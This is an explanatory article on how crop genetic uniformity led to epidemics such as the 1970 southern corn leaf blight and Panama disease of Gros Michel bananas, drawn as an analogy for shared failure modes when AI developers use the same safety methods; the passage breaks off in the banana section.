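# Crop Genetic Uniformity and Epidemics as an Analogy for Uniform AI Safety Methods

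## How shared genes make a crop vulnerable, and what a shared method means in AI

Crop genetic uniformity means that most plants of a crop, across a region or a whole country, carry the same genes or the same version of some important gene. Farmers and food processors generally want uniform plants because they suit the same machines and sell as one product. But a disease that can attack one of these plants can attack nearly all of them, as southern corn leaf blight did in the United States in 1970. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, have a similar worry about their own methods. The leading AI developers use similar techniques to train and safeguard their models, so a condition that defeats one company's safeguards might defeat everyone's. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the overlap between such failures a crucial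 question for the field.

### Uniformity and vulnerability

The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, gives the usual definition of genetic vulnerability in *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). A crop is genetically vulnerable when its genes make it uniformly susceptible to a hazard, so that a disaster is possible. The hazard may be a pest, a pathogen (a disease-causing organism, such as a fungus) or an environmental condition such as drought. The risk depends on how uniform the crop is for the trait that controls susceptibility and on how much land the susceptible variety covers.

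The words "for the trait" matter because, as the Council warns, "uniformity and susceptibility need not be synonymous". A crop can be uniform in height, ripening date and grain quality without sharing a serious weakness. It can also be varied overall and still share the one gene that makes it vulnerable. American farmers in 1970 grew many varieties of corn, but most contained T cytoplasm, a maternally inherited cell material that stopped the plants making pollen and also made them susceptible to the blight.

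A count of varieties is a poor measure of a crop's vulnerability. Uniformity in the genes that control resistance is a better measure, but the Council found such data scarce and noted that a variety's pedigree usually does not reveal where its important resistance genes came from. A field can also be uniform even when each plant in it is genetically diverse. Breeders make a modern corn hybrid by crossing two inbred lines, so each plant carries two different versions of many genes, but all plants of that hybrid are genetically identical to one another.

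### Three conditions for an epidemic

Susceptible plants are not enough to start an epidemic. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons, lists three necessary conditions:

- a susceptible host;
- a virulent pathogen, meaning one that can overcome the host's defences;
- a favourable environment, which for many fungi means warm, damp weather.

Bauer judged that the 1970 blight would not have spread widely if any one of them had been missing. The next summer partly tested this idea. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and farmers had again planted a good deal of susceptible seed, but cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held the disease in check, and the harvest set a yield record. Farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected, so the weather was not the only difference, but Bauer ranked it as the most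 important factor in 1971.

A vulnerable crop can therefore do well for years. Good harvests may mean that the crop has no shared weakness, or only that a pathogen able to exploit the weakness has not yet coincided with weather that favors it. Farmers have little reason to find out which is true, and the National Research Council observed that they generally do not worry about vulnerability until it affects production.

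### Resistance from one gene and from many

Plant breeders distinguish between resistance that comes from a single gene with a large effect ("vertical" or major-gene resistance) and resistance that comes from many genes with small effects ("horizontal" or quantitative resistance). Vertical resistance is often very strong, but a pathogen can overcome it with one genetic change.

*Beyond Resistance Genes* (De Silva and Fernando, 2026) describes how major resistance genes protect plants from fungi. An invading fungus secretes proteins called effectors into the plant, where they suppress its defences or otherwise aid infection. A plant with a major resistance gene makes a receptor that detects one particular effector. Detection causes the plant's cells around the infection site to die rapidly, starving the fungus.

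This reaction depends on one receptor detecting one effector. If the fungal gene for the effector mutates or disappears, the receptor has nothing to detect and the reaction never starts. *Variation in the AvrSr35 gene determines Sr35 resistance against wheat stem rust* documents a case involving the wheat gene *Sr35*, which protects against stem rust as long as the fungus makes a protein called AvrSr35. In strains that could infect *Sr35* wheat, researchers found that a mobile element, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, had inserted itself into the gene for AvrSr35 and disabled it. Losing an effector may do the fungus little harm because, as De Silva and Fernando point out, pathogens often have several that do the same job.

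Breeders call this the breakdown of resistance, although the plant itself has not changed. Pathogens occur in races, which are forms distinguished by which host varieties they can attack. The plant's resistance gene still works against the old race, but not against a new one that has appeared.

Planting a single resistance gene widely makes a race that overcomes it more dangerous, because the first such mutant has an enormous area of plants to infect. The wheat gene *Sr31* is a well-known example of what plant pathologists call boom and bust. *Virulence gains in the Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici PstS10 lineage* reports that the gene's spread through the Americas, Europe and Asia in the 1970s led to the near disappearance of stem rust over the next two decades. Then a race called Ug99 emerged in Uganda in the late 1990s. Up to 80 percent of the world's wheat varieties were vulnerable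 to it, according to *k-mer-based GWAS reveals a candidate avirulence gene and structural variation*.

Resistance from many genes usually makes symptoms milder and slows an epidemic without stopping it, but it tends to last because no single mutation in the pathogen undoes all of it. However, *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* cites growing evidence of pathogens that overcome many-gene resistance too, and a mutation in one barley gene, *mlo*, has protected European barley from powdery mildew for almost four decades. The mutation knocks out a plant protein that restrains the barley's own immune response, so the fungus cannot escape simply by dropping an effector, as it can with a receptor. The number of genes is therefore a rough guide to how long resistance will last, and how much a pathogen would have to change seems to matter more.

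Breeders can raise that requirement by "pyramiding", or putting several major genes into one variety so that a single mutation is no longer enough. *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* simulated this for rust diseases of cereals. With one major gene, the fungus established itself on the resistant variety in less than a year. With two, it first infected a resistant plant after 8.3 years on average and took 20.7 years on average to establish itself. The timing depended heavily on chance, and in the middle 90 percent of runs the first infection came between 0.4 and 23.4 years after the start.

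### A threshold for spread

A simple formula connects the share of susceptible plants to the course of an epidemic. It starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one infected plant causes when all the others are susceptible. The disease spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Now suppose that some of the plants are resistant. Murray-Watson and Cunniffe (2022), in *How the epidemiology of disease-resistant and disease-tolerant varieties affects grower behaviour*, modelled tomato fields of two types and showed that the reproduction number of the mixture is an average of the two types' own numbers, weighted by how much of each the growers plant. If the resistant type passes on no disease at all, its term is zero, which leaves

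R = R0 × f

where f is the susceptible share of the plants and R is the reproduction number of the mixed crop. Take R0 = 5 and f = 0.85, which is close to the share of American corn that contained T cytoplasm in 1970 (the value of R0 is only for illustration). Then R = 5 × 0.85 = 4.25, and the disease spreads almost as fast as it would in a wholly susceptible crop. It dies out only when R falls below 1, which requires f to fall below 1/R0, or 0.2. More than four plants in five have to be resistant.

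Stopping a real plant disease can require a far larger share of resistant plants. Mikaberidze, Mundt and Bonhoeffer (2014), in *The effect of spatial scales on the reproductive fitness of plant pathogens*, used two field experiments to estimate R0 for wheat stripe rust in large fields. Their estimates were 38 and 65, compared with the 14 to 18 they cite for measles. If R0 were about 50, about 98 percent of the wheat would have to be resistant to stop the disease from spreading.

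| Susceptible share (f) | R if R0 = 5 | R if R0 = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.25 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

Diversity can slow an epidemic even when it falls short of the threshold needed to stop one. Halving f from 0.85 to 0.425 in the first example leaves R at about 2.1, so the disease still spreads. But one diseased plant leads to about 43 new cases in the fifth round of infection instead of nearly 1,400. In a crop with a fixed harvest date, a delay of that size can save most of the yield.

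Imperfect resistance lowers the threshold. If the disease still has a reproduction number of 0.5 when the resistant variety is grown alone, the susceptible share has to fall below about 0.11, compared with 0.2 for perfect resistance. A tolerant variety, which yields well while infected, may not help at all, because it can still infect its neighbours.

The formula assumes that an infected plant is equally likely to infect any other plant, near or far, but real spores mostly land close by. Mikaberidze and colleagues calculated that R0 for stripe rust rises steeply as a square field grows to about thirty metres on a side and then levels off, so R0 depends on the layout of the crop as well as on the disease. Layout also matters for f. If half the farms in a county grow a resistant variety and half a susceptible one, f is 0.5 for the county but 1 inside each susceptible field, where most of the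 transmission happens. *Analytical approximation for invasion and endemic thresholds* also cautions that R0 estimates from models that leave out space can fail once the calculation includes chance and individual hosts.

The formula also describes only one race of the pathogen at a time, and f depends on the race. If a crop relies on a single resistance gene, f may be close to zero for every race now in the fields and close to 1 for a race that has just lost the matching effector. f can therefore jump even if farmers keep planting the same crop.

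### Training, testing and methodological monoculture

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model in stages. In pre-training, a developer runs a huge amount of text, images or other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, which for a text model are mostly errors in predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of information but often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly.

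Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers use its scores to train the first model towards answers that people would approve of. Dung and Mai describe human feedback as a default ingredient at current levels of capability. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This way, a smaller model can learn much of a stronger one's behaviour from comparatively few examples.

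Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, and often add safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict risk in real use. Plant breeders have a related problem, since a resistance gene that works in their trial plots has been tested only against the pathogen races present there.

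Methodological monoculture means that most AI developers rely on the same methods to train, align (get a model to behave as its developers intend) and test their models. The models need not be copies of one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that even models built on different base models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar optimisation, including the use of human feedback. For example, most leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

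The Council's warning about crops also applies to this definition. The shared gene corresponds to a shared failure mode, a condition under which a safety method stops protecting. Two companies' models can differ in size, data and purpose and still depend on safeguards that fail under the same condition. A method that every developer uses poses no great danger if it has no serious failure mode, just as a uniform crop is safe from a disease it resists.

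Methodological monoculture differs from "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders use the same algorithm to make decisions, so an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who examine this arrangement in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have overstated its harm, and they refuse to condemn it based on a quick analogy with agriculture.

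## The 1970 southern corn leaf blight

In 1970 a fungus that American farmers had considered a minor nuisance spread from Florida to Canada, and the national corn harvest was roughly 15 percent smaller than expected. Plant scientists have since used the episode as the standard example of the dangers of genetic uniformity. The uniformity came from one small gene that seed companies had spread through most of the country's corn while looking for a cheaper way to make hybrid seed.

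### Making hybrid seed without pulling tassels

A corn plant has ears and, at the top, a tassel that sheds pollen, so it can fertilise itself as well as its neighbours. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines in the same field and stops one of them, the female line, from shedding pollen, so that all the seed on the female plants comes from a cross with the other line. The traditional method is detasseling, in which workers pull the tassel off every female plant before it sheds, nowadays after machines have made a first pass. By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region that grows most American corn, planted nothing but hybrids, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Seed companies therefore had to pay many workers to detassel corn every summer, and each tassel they missed left some inbred seed mixed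 in with the hybrid seed.

T cytoplasm did the same job genetically. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* records that P. C. Mangelsdorf, at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, found male-sterile plants in the mid-1930s in a variety called Mexican June and in varieties derived from it. The trait later proved to lie in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. A corn plant inherits its cytoplasm only from its mother, so a breeder could make a sterile version of an inbred line by crossing a sterile plant with pollen from that line, then crossing the offspring with the same line for several generations. The resulting plants had almost entirely the nuclear genes of the chosen line but kept the Texas cytoplasm.

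Farmers, unlike seed companies, need their corn to make pollen, because the ears set no grain without it. Breeders therefore chose male parents with nuclear genes that restore fertility. *Expression in yeast of the T-URF13 protein from Texas male-sterile maize mitochondria* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 1990) names two such genes, *Rf1* and *Rf2*, which work only in combination. A restored plant sheds pollen normally and looks like any other corn plant, but it still contains T cytoplasm.

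Breeders knew of other sterile cytoplasms. Shike explains in *When the Corn Died* that they preferred T because it stayed sterile in hot weather. Its use grew through the 1960s, and Bauer put its share of the 1970 crop at 85 to 90 percent.

### One protein with two effects

The weakness of T cytoplasm lies in its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own. The process that kills the plant's cells goes as follows:

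1. T mitochondria contain a gene, *T-urf13*, that normal corn lacks. It arose when parts of two other stretches of mitochondrial DNA joined together. About 88 percent of it comes from a region that normally codes for no protein at all, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*.
2. The plant makes a small protein, T-URF13, from this gene. The protein sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, which has to hold an electrical charge for the cell to get its energy.
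3. Race T of the blight fungus releases a poison called T-toxin. The toxin binds to T-URF13, and the protein then forms pores in the membrane.
4. The charge drains away, calcium and other substances leak out, and the cell dies.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the protein alone could cause this sensitivity. They put *T-urf13* into baker's yeast, with an added sequence that directed the protein into the yeast's mitochondria, and grew the yeast on glycerol, a food it can use only if its mitochondria work. T-toxin kept these cells from growing properly. So did the toxin of a second corn fungus and methomyl, an insecticide that acts on T mitochondria in the same way. In one test with the second fungus's toxin, the yeast formed only about a quarter as many colonies as it did without the toxin, and those colonies had lost the added gene. Yeast that made the protein but did not take it into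 the mitochondria was unharmed.

There is good evidence that the same gene causes the sterility. When researchers grew new plants from cultured T-cytoplasm tissue, some were fertile again. Almost all of these were also resistant to the toxin and no longer made the protein. Most had lost the gene, and in one mutant an insertion of five DNA letters had cut it short, as *URF13-T codes for a 13kd polypeptide* reports. It is less clear how the protein stops pollen from forming. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* treats the sterility and the pore-forming as separate toxic effects of the protein. In practice, seed companies could not keep the sterility while breeding out the sensitivity to the toxin. Restorer genes lower the amount of T-URF13 in the plant, but Huang and colleagues cite work showing that restored plants are still sensitive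 to the toxin.

The rest of the plant's genes made almost no difference. Comstock, in *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, found that susceptible seedlings with T cytoplasm were at least 80 times more sensitive to the toxin than seedlings with normal cytoplasm. Comstock detected no differences in tolerance among 17 susceptible lines with T cytoplasm, or among 45 lines with normal cytoplasm. American corn was not very diverse in its nuclear genes. In 1969, six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71 percent of the country's corn land, according to *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, the opening chapter of a 1993 National Research Council report. Judging by Comstock's seedlings, though, sixty lines would have fared no better against race T if they all had T cytoplasm.

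In the single-gene resistance described earlier, a plant protein detects something that the fungus makes, and the fungus escapes by losing it. T-URF13 instead gives the fungus a target, so race T needed extra genes to make the toxin. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found related genes in nine other fungal species and concluded that they are ancient. The blight fungus probably acquired its copies from another species, though nobody knows how or when. The toxin would have been of little use on normal corn, which Comstock found to be about as tolerant of it as radish, cucumber and other plants that the fungus does not infect. It became useful on corn with T cytoplasm, which covered tens of millions of acres by the late 1960s.

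### The warnings

Breeders had looked for side effects of male sterility. In an early comparison, Everett and Loesch measured more than 500 sterile plants and more than 500 fertile ones and found no significant difference in height. The sterile plants also yielded as well as the fertile ones. The only sign of trouble was a very preliminary test in which sterile plants were more susceptible to two known diseases. The follow-up, *Reaction of cytoplasmic male sterile plants to Gibberella zeae and Ustilago zeae*, found no difference in stalk rot and more tassel smut in the fertile plants. These plants may not have had T cytoplasm. Even if they did, such tests could only cover diseases already present.

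The first report of real damage came from the Philippines. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new form of the fungus there to 1961. A fuller account, which is hostile to the seed industry, appears in Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a chapter reprinted from a 1985 book. Two Philippine breeders published reports in 1962 and 1965 of heavy damage to some of their hybrids, going back to 1957. They had bred those hybrids from American inbred lines with T cytoplasm. Philippine researchers suspected the cytoplasm itself early on: Villareal (1963), in *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*, made it the subject of a master's thesis. (*Helminthosporium* is an old name for the blight fungus.)

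Two American scientists followed up on the reports. Donald Duvick, of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, wrote in 1965 that nobody had noticed a difference between T and normal cytoplasm in the United States. He suggested that T cytoplasm made plants slightly less vigorous and that Philippine conditions made this worse. In 1963, Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, and his group exposed the inbred lines that had suffered in the Philippines to the fungus, both with and without T cytoplasm. This was the right experiment, but the fungus they used was not race T. They found no difference and did not publish.

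A second warning, about a different disease, came from Wisconsin. In the fall of 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the state university, examined a seed producer's corn with unfamiliar symptoms and traced them to a fungus of the genus *Phyllosticta*. The next spring was cool and wet, and the disease, which Worf's group named yellow leaf blight, became common. Worf noticed that in the seed producers' fields the female rows, which had T cytoplasm, were badly diseased, while the male rows were hardly affected. He and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with T cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

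This fungus makes the second toxin that Huang and colleagues later tested on yeast, and the toxin targets the same protein. By the end of the 1968 season, two years before the epidemic, American researchers had shown in a controlled trial that T cytoplasm made corn susceptible to a disease. Worf presented the result to seed producers that fall and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. A leading distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" The story comes from recollections that Worf wrote in 2020, published by UW–Madison Plant Pathology, so the details may have been embellished over fifty years. The field result does not depend on his memory, since in 1970 Worf, Arny and two colleagues published an account of the disease and of how different inbreds reacted to it.

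Race T may have reached the Corn Belt in 1968. Doyle describes an unexplained ear rot that summer on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa. Scientists took it for a mixture of yellow leaf blight and another familiar disease. One company, Funk Brothers, noticed that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and went back to producing an older type of hybrid. In 1969 the problem returned in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa, and by September Hooker's group had isolated race T from an Illinois cornfield.

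In the spring of 1970 Hooker wrote the warning that people now quote most often. He pointed out that American hybrids came from many different inbred lines, but "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", and most of the crop was vulnerable to a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. It was too late to do much for that year's crop because the seed had been in storage since the previous fall, as Shike notes. Hooker's paper did not appear until August, when the blight was already in the Corn Belt.

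### From Florida to Ontario

Observers first reported the 1970 outbreak in February, near Belle Glade in southern Florida. By mid-May, southern Alabama and Mississippi had heavy infestations. By 18 June, the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi and had reached coastal Texas. Damp winds from the south carried the spores into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, then into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. Bauer reports that the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario by late August.

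The fungus could produce a new generation about every ten days and kill the leaves of a very susceptible plant in little more time than that. This form, race T, also did more damage than race O, the older and usual form. Race O normally attacks only leaves, but race T also attacks stalks, husks and ears, according to Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019). Farmers could therefore lose the grain as well as the leaves that fed it.

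The weather favored the blight in many places. Farm Progress (2020) reports that in Minnesota, June and July were two to three degrees Fahrenheit warmer than usual, and rain fell on half the days in many counties between May and July. Under those conditions, a spore could infect a plant within six to eight hours. Even so, the blight affected only about 15 percent of Minnesota's corn acreage, perhaps partly because it did not arrive until late July. Farther west, drought limited the disease.

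One field in Indiana gave a rough idea of how much yield farmers were losing by planting corn with T cytoplasm. Terry Williams, a young Pioneer scientist, had given his father enough seed to plant fifteen acres near Vincennes with a new hybrid that the company's breeders had not yet converted to T cytoplasm. The field stood out so much that farmers drove in to ask what his father had done differently. Williams told Shike that yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre were not unusual in badly drained fields and river bottoms elsewhere.

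On 1 August, as the blight spread, the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest of 4.7 billion bushels. Two weeks later, after reports of blight in Iowa, rumours that half the crop might be lost set off a panic on the Chicago Board of Trade, where traders bought and sold 193 million bushels of corn in one day. Neither the forecast nor the rumour was close to the eventual result.

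### How much the blight destroyed

The official figures give only the gap between forecast and harvest, so they don't separate corn lost to the blight from corn lost in other ways. The forecast on 1 July was 83.1 bushels an acre, and by December the estimated harvest was 71.7. Bauer calls this a reduction of 15 percent, but it is 13.7 percent. He also gives a shortfall of about 700 million bushels from an expected 4.8 billion, which is 14.6 percent and may be the source of his 15 percent figure. He attributes this shortfall to blight combined with severe drought in some areas, but many later accounts repeat the 15 percent figure without mentioning the drought.

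Two more recent estimates are close to Bauer's. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put the loss at about 16 percent of the crop. Instead of using the forecast, *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) fits a straight line to each county's yields from 1950 to 1969, extends it to 1970 and compares it with the actual harvest. Total production was about 15 percent below the trend, but this method does not separate blight from weather either.

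| Source | Loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 11.4 bushels an acre (13.7%); about 700 million bushels | Shortfall from forecast; the bushel total explicitly includes drought |
| *mapping the 1970 corn blight* | About 15% | Shortfall from the 1950–69 trend, all causes |
| Bruns | 15%; $1 billion | Attributed to the blight |
| Balint-Kurti and Pataky | About 16%; $8 billion in current money | Attributed to the blight |
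| Doyle | 15%; 1.02 billion bushels; about $1 billion | Attributed to the blight |
| Shike | 25% | Share of the crop that the blight "ravaged" |

Doyle's figures are inconsistent. A loss of 1.02 billion bushels would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop, but 15 percent of that crop is only about 720 million bushels. Shike's 25 percent is hard to reconcile with the harvest if it means lost grain. It may refer to the area affected, or it may come from an estimate for Illinois alone that the state's secretary of agriculture made in August 1970. The dollar figures differ less than they seem to, because $1 billion in 1970 was worth at least $6 billion by 2015, according to Bruns, and is worth more now.

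About 15 percent is a sound estimate of the national shortfall but only a rough measure of the damage from the blight. Drought in the western Corn Belt added to the shortfall. But as Hooker pointed out in 1972, good weather gave some northern states above-normal yields, which offset part of the damage elsewhere. The county analysis shows yields far below trend in the Southeast and poor yields in the southern Corn Belt, but normal or good yields in much of the north and west.

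### The mild year and the return to detasseling

Seed companies did not have enough resistant seed for 1971. They had grown extra supplies over the winter in places like Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but Doyle reports that fully resistant seed would cover only about 23 percent of the nation's corn. Shike's figure is about half, but it includes partially resistant seed, some of which was a blend in which only half the seeds were resistant. Companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South, hoping to create a buffer against the disease's spread north, and sold T-cytoplasm seed in the northern and western states that had escaped the worst of 1970. Some farmers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload.

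The cool, dry midsummer of 1971 was the main reason there was no second epidemic, but the warm, dry spring also helped. It let Corn Belt farmers plant ten days to two weeks earlier than normal, so in many areas the crop was nearly mature before the blight became serious. Bauer had unusually good data because an experiment called the Corn Blight Watch tracked the disease across the region with field visits every two weeks and observations from aircraft. In the last week of August, about 55 percent of the acreage had slight or mild infection, and only about 5 percent had severe infection.

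Farmers outside the deep South planted 5 to 20 percent more resistant seed than expected, and resistant seed made up a larger share where the blight had been worst the year before. But Bauer found that the parts of the Corn Belt most severely infected in 1971 had very little susceptible T-cytoplasm seed. Areas that had relied on susceptible seed mostly escaped severe infection. This supports his view that the weather mattered more than the seed, since if seed had been the main factor, the areas with more susceptible seed should have been hit hardest.

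Seed companies gave up T cytoplasm and went back to pulling tassels. By the 1972 planting season they had enough normal-cytoplasm seed for everyone, and race T stopped being a problem. The change was quick because nobody had to find or breed a new form of resistance. A male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so a company that maintains one must also keep a fertile version of the same line with normal cytoplasm. Companies therefore already had the replacement for T cytoplasm, and only had to multiply it and hire crews to pull the tassels. *Blight is right* quotes one of Hooker's colleagues as saying that the experiments that identified the problem had also identified the solution. This is true of few crop diseases. If every normal-cytoplasm line had disappeared during the 1960s, the same discovery would have left farmers with nothing to plant.

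### Mistake, bad luck or exaggeration

The usual account of the blight is that breeders and seed companies made a serious mistake. The 1972 National Academy of Sciences inquiry blamed the crop's uniformity, and Bruns concludes that the seed business should never again narrow a crop's genetics so far. Doyle goes further and describes an industry that changed the nation's corn for profit without understanding what it was doing.

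Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject the charge that breeders should have known better. They describe the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky consequence of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, and they see its quick end as a success for publicly funded research. They still take uniformity seriously, and Pataky had told Shike years earlier that without diversity "we are vulnerable".

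The record up to 1967 mostly supports them. Duvick considered the Philippine reports and Hooker tested them, but the test failed because it did not include race T. Scientists also had little reason to think that cytoplasm affected disease. In nearly every case they knew of, resistance depended on genes in the nucleus, and Hooker called the role of the cytoplasm "most unusual". A careful breeder who checked the crop's diversity in 1965 would have counted inbred lines and perhaps worried about those. Duvick's reasoning was weaker than Hooker's, though, because the lack of any observed difference in the United States meant little if the strain that revealed the difference had not yet arrived there.

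The luck argument is weaker after 1968. Worf and Arny's trial, done in the United States with matched lines, showed a clear effect of T cytoplasm on disease. Companies also had just about enough time to act on it. About eighteen months passed between Worf's meeting with the seed producers and the planting of the 1970 crop, and when the epidemic later forced companies to replace T cytoplasm completely, they took about twenty months, from August 1970 to the spring of 1972. Even a partial switch would have reduced the amount of susceptible corn in the ground, and Funk Brothers made one, if Doyle is right. In fairness to the other companies, Worf had recommended normal cytoplasm only for vulnerable sites, and yellow leaf blight was a much smaller problem than the epidemic that followed, so few companies would have gone back to detasseling every field because of it.

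The existence of yellow leaf blight also makes the epidemic look less like an accident. Two different fungi, each with a toxin that acts on the same protein, became a problem in American corn within about three years of each other. Condon and colleagues found that the two did not swap toxin genes at the time of the epidemic, and they describe the timing as a coincidence. It might be, but a huge area of T-cytoplasm corn would favour any fungus that could exploit it, and the more such fungi there are, the less any single outbreak depends on luck. Nobody could have predicted race T in particular, but it was more predictable that something would eventually exploit a weakness in such a uniform crop and that the damage would then be very widespread.

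Other critics say the episode has been exaggerated. A commenter whose argument prompted the post *Blight is right* described showing an audience at CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre, a chart of about seventy years of American corn yields with the dates removed. Nobody could pick out 1970. *Blight is right* tried the same thing and agreed that the year does not look extraordinary. Removing the long upward trend makes 1970 easier to see, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage. Another participant asked whether the absence of any comparable epidemic since 1970 means that American fields are already diverse enough.

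The critics are right about the national average, and it is an exaggeration to say that the blight nearly starved America. But the average is a poor guide to the danger, because it combines ruined fields in Georgia with good harvests in the north, and because drought protected a large area of susceptible corn in the west that season. *Blight is right* argues that 1970 had fine weather, so the disease must have caused the dip. This overlooks the drought, but the paper is right in its main reply to the critics, which is that the diversity that mattered here was in the cytoplasm, and there was almost none.

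The United States could also absorb the loss more easily than most countries. It had grain in storage from earlier years, and it fed much of its corn to livestock, which could eat other grains. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, thought a failure on the same scale would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

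## The Gros Michel banana and its Cavendish replacement

Gros Michel was the main export banana until the middle of the twentieth century. A soil fungus was killing it with Fusarium wilt, better known as Panama disease, but the export trade took about seventy years to give up the variety. By comparison, seed companies removed T cytoplasm from American corn in under two years. Banana companies eventually replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, the banana now in nearly every supermarket, but a newer race of the same fungus kills Cavendish too.

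### Why the trade relied on one banana

Wild bananas have hard seeds throughout their flesh. The American Society for Microbiology's *Clone Wars* (2021) explains that the bananas people eat are seedless because they are triploid, meaning they have three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. Growers have to propagate them from the plant's underground stem or from suckers, the shoots that grow from it, so each new plant is a clone, genetically almost identical to its parent. A Gros Michel plantation was in effect many thousands of copies of one plant, which made it more uniform than the American corn crop of 1970, whose nuclear genes varied somewhat.

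Bananas as a whole are diverse, and uniformity is most extreme in the small share grown for export. Smallholders growing for domestic markets produce about 84 percent of the world's crop, according to *Fusarium Wilt of Banana, a Recurring Threat to Global Banana Production*.

That trade began with small, risky shipments. Ploetz (2005), in *Panama Disease*, describes New York receiving thirty bunches of red bananas from Cuba in 1804. Sailing ships were so slow that whole cargoes sometimes ripened on the way and were lost. Steamships and railways changed this. Minor Keith, later a founder of the United Fruit Company, began building railways in Costa Rica in 1871 and planted bananas beside the tracks. By 1905 the banana had gone from a luxury to "the poor man's fruit".

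Gros Michel suited this business well. It bore huge bunches of large, tasty fruit that resisted bruising, so workers could load whole bunches into railway cars and ships without packing. The fruit stayed on the bunch until a shopkeeper sold it. A single clone also ripened predictably, which mattered because a cargo that ripened at sea was worthless, and shoppers learned to expect the same fruit every time. Bananas were cheap partly because this variety was tough, so a company switching to another would have had to change much more than its plants.

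### How Panama disease kills a plant

The fungus that causes the disease, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, lives in soil. *The Epidemiology of Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Pegg, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes how it infects a plant. Thick-walled resting spores germinate when nutrients leak from a nearby root. The fungus enters through the tips of the finer roots and grows between the cells until it reaches the xylem, the vessels that carry water up the plant. Living tissue near the root tip usually stops it there, and by one estimate only about one infection in twenty reaches the underground stem. But a banana plant has many roots, and only one infection has to reach the stem for the plant to develop the disease.

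The fungus produces new spores inside the mature vessels, and the plant's water carries them upwards. Perforated plates at the ends of the vessels catch the spores until they germinate, grow through the holes and release more spores on the other side. In one plant twelve metres tall, the fungus travelled from the underground stem to the top in less than two weeks.

The plant defends itself by plugging its vessels with gels and with outgrowths from neighbouring cells. A resistant banana does this while the fungus is still in the roots, which seals the fungus off. A susceptible one plugs its vessels only after the fungus has spread through the plant, and the plugs add to the blockage. The leaves turn yellow, starting with the oldest, then wilt, and the plant dies from lack of water even in wet soil.

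Growers usually notice the disease too late because symptoms take two to six months to appear. This is partly because a banana plant has two to three times the water-carrying capacity it needs and can lose much of it without wilting. During those months, a worker may dig up an infected sucker that looks healthy and plant it in clean ground. When the plant dies, its rotting tissue releases new resting spores into the soil, where the fungus can survive for more than forty years, according to *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4*. The fungus can also live in other plants without making them ill, and Pegg and colleagues found no chemical treatment that works. An infested field is therefore unsuitable for susceptible bananas for most of a grower's working life.

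### Seventy years of moving to new land

Joseph Bancroft, a doctor in Brisbane, found the disease in 1874 on a different variety. In a report two years later, he suspected a fungus, recognised that healthy-looking suckers could carry the disease, and advised growers to check the inside of each sucker before planting it. The advice was good but did not spread widely. Ploetz notes that J. E. Higgins, who proposed a fungal cause in Hawaii in 1904, had never heard of Bancroft's work.

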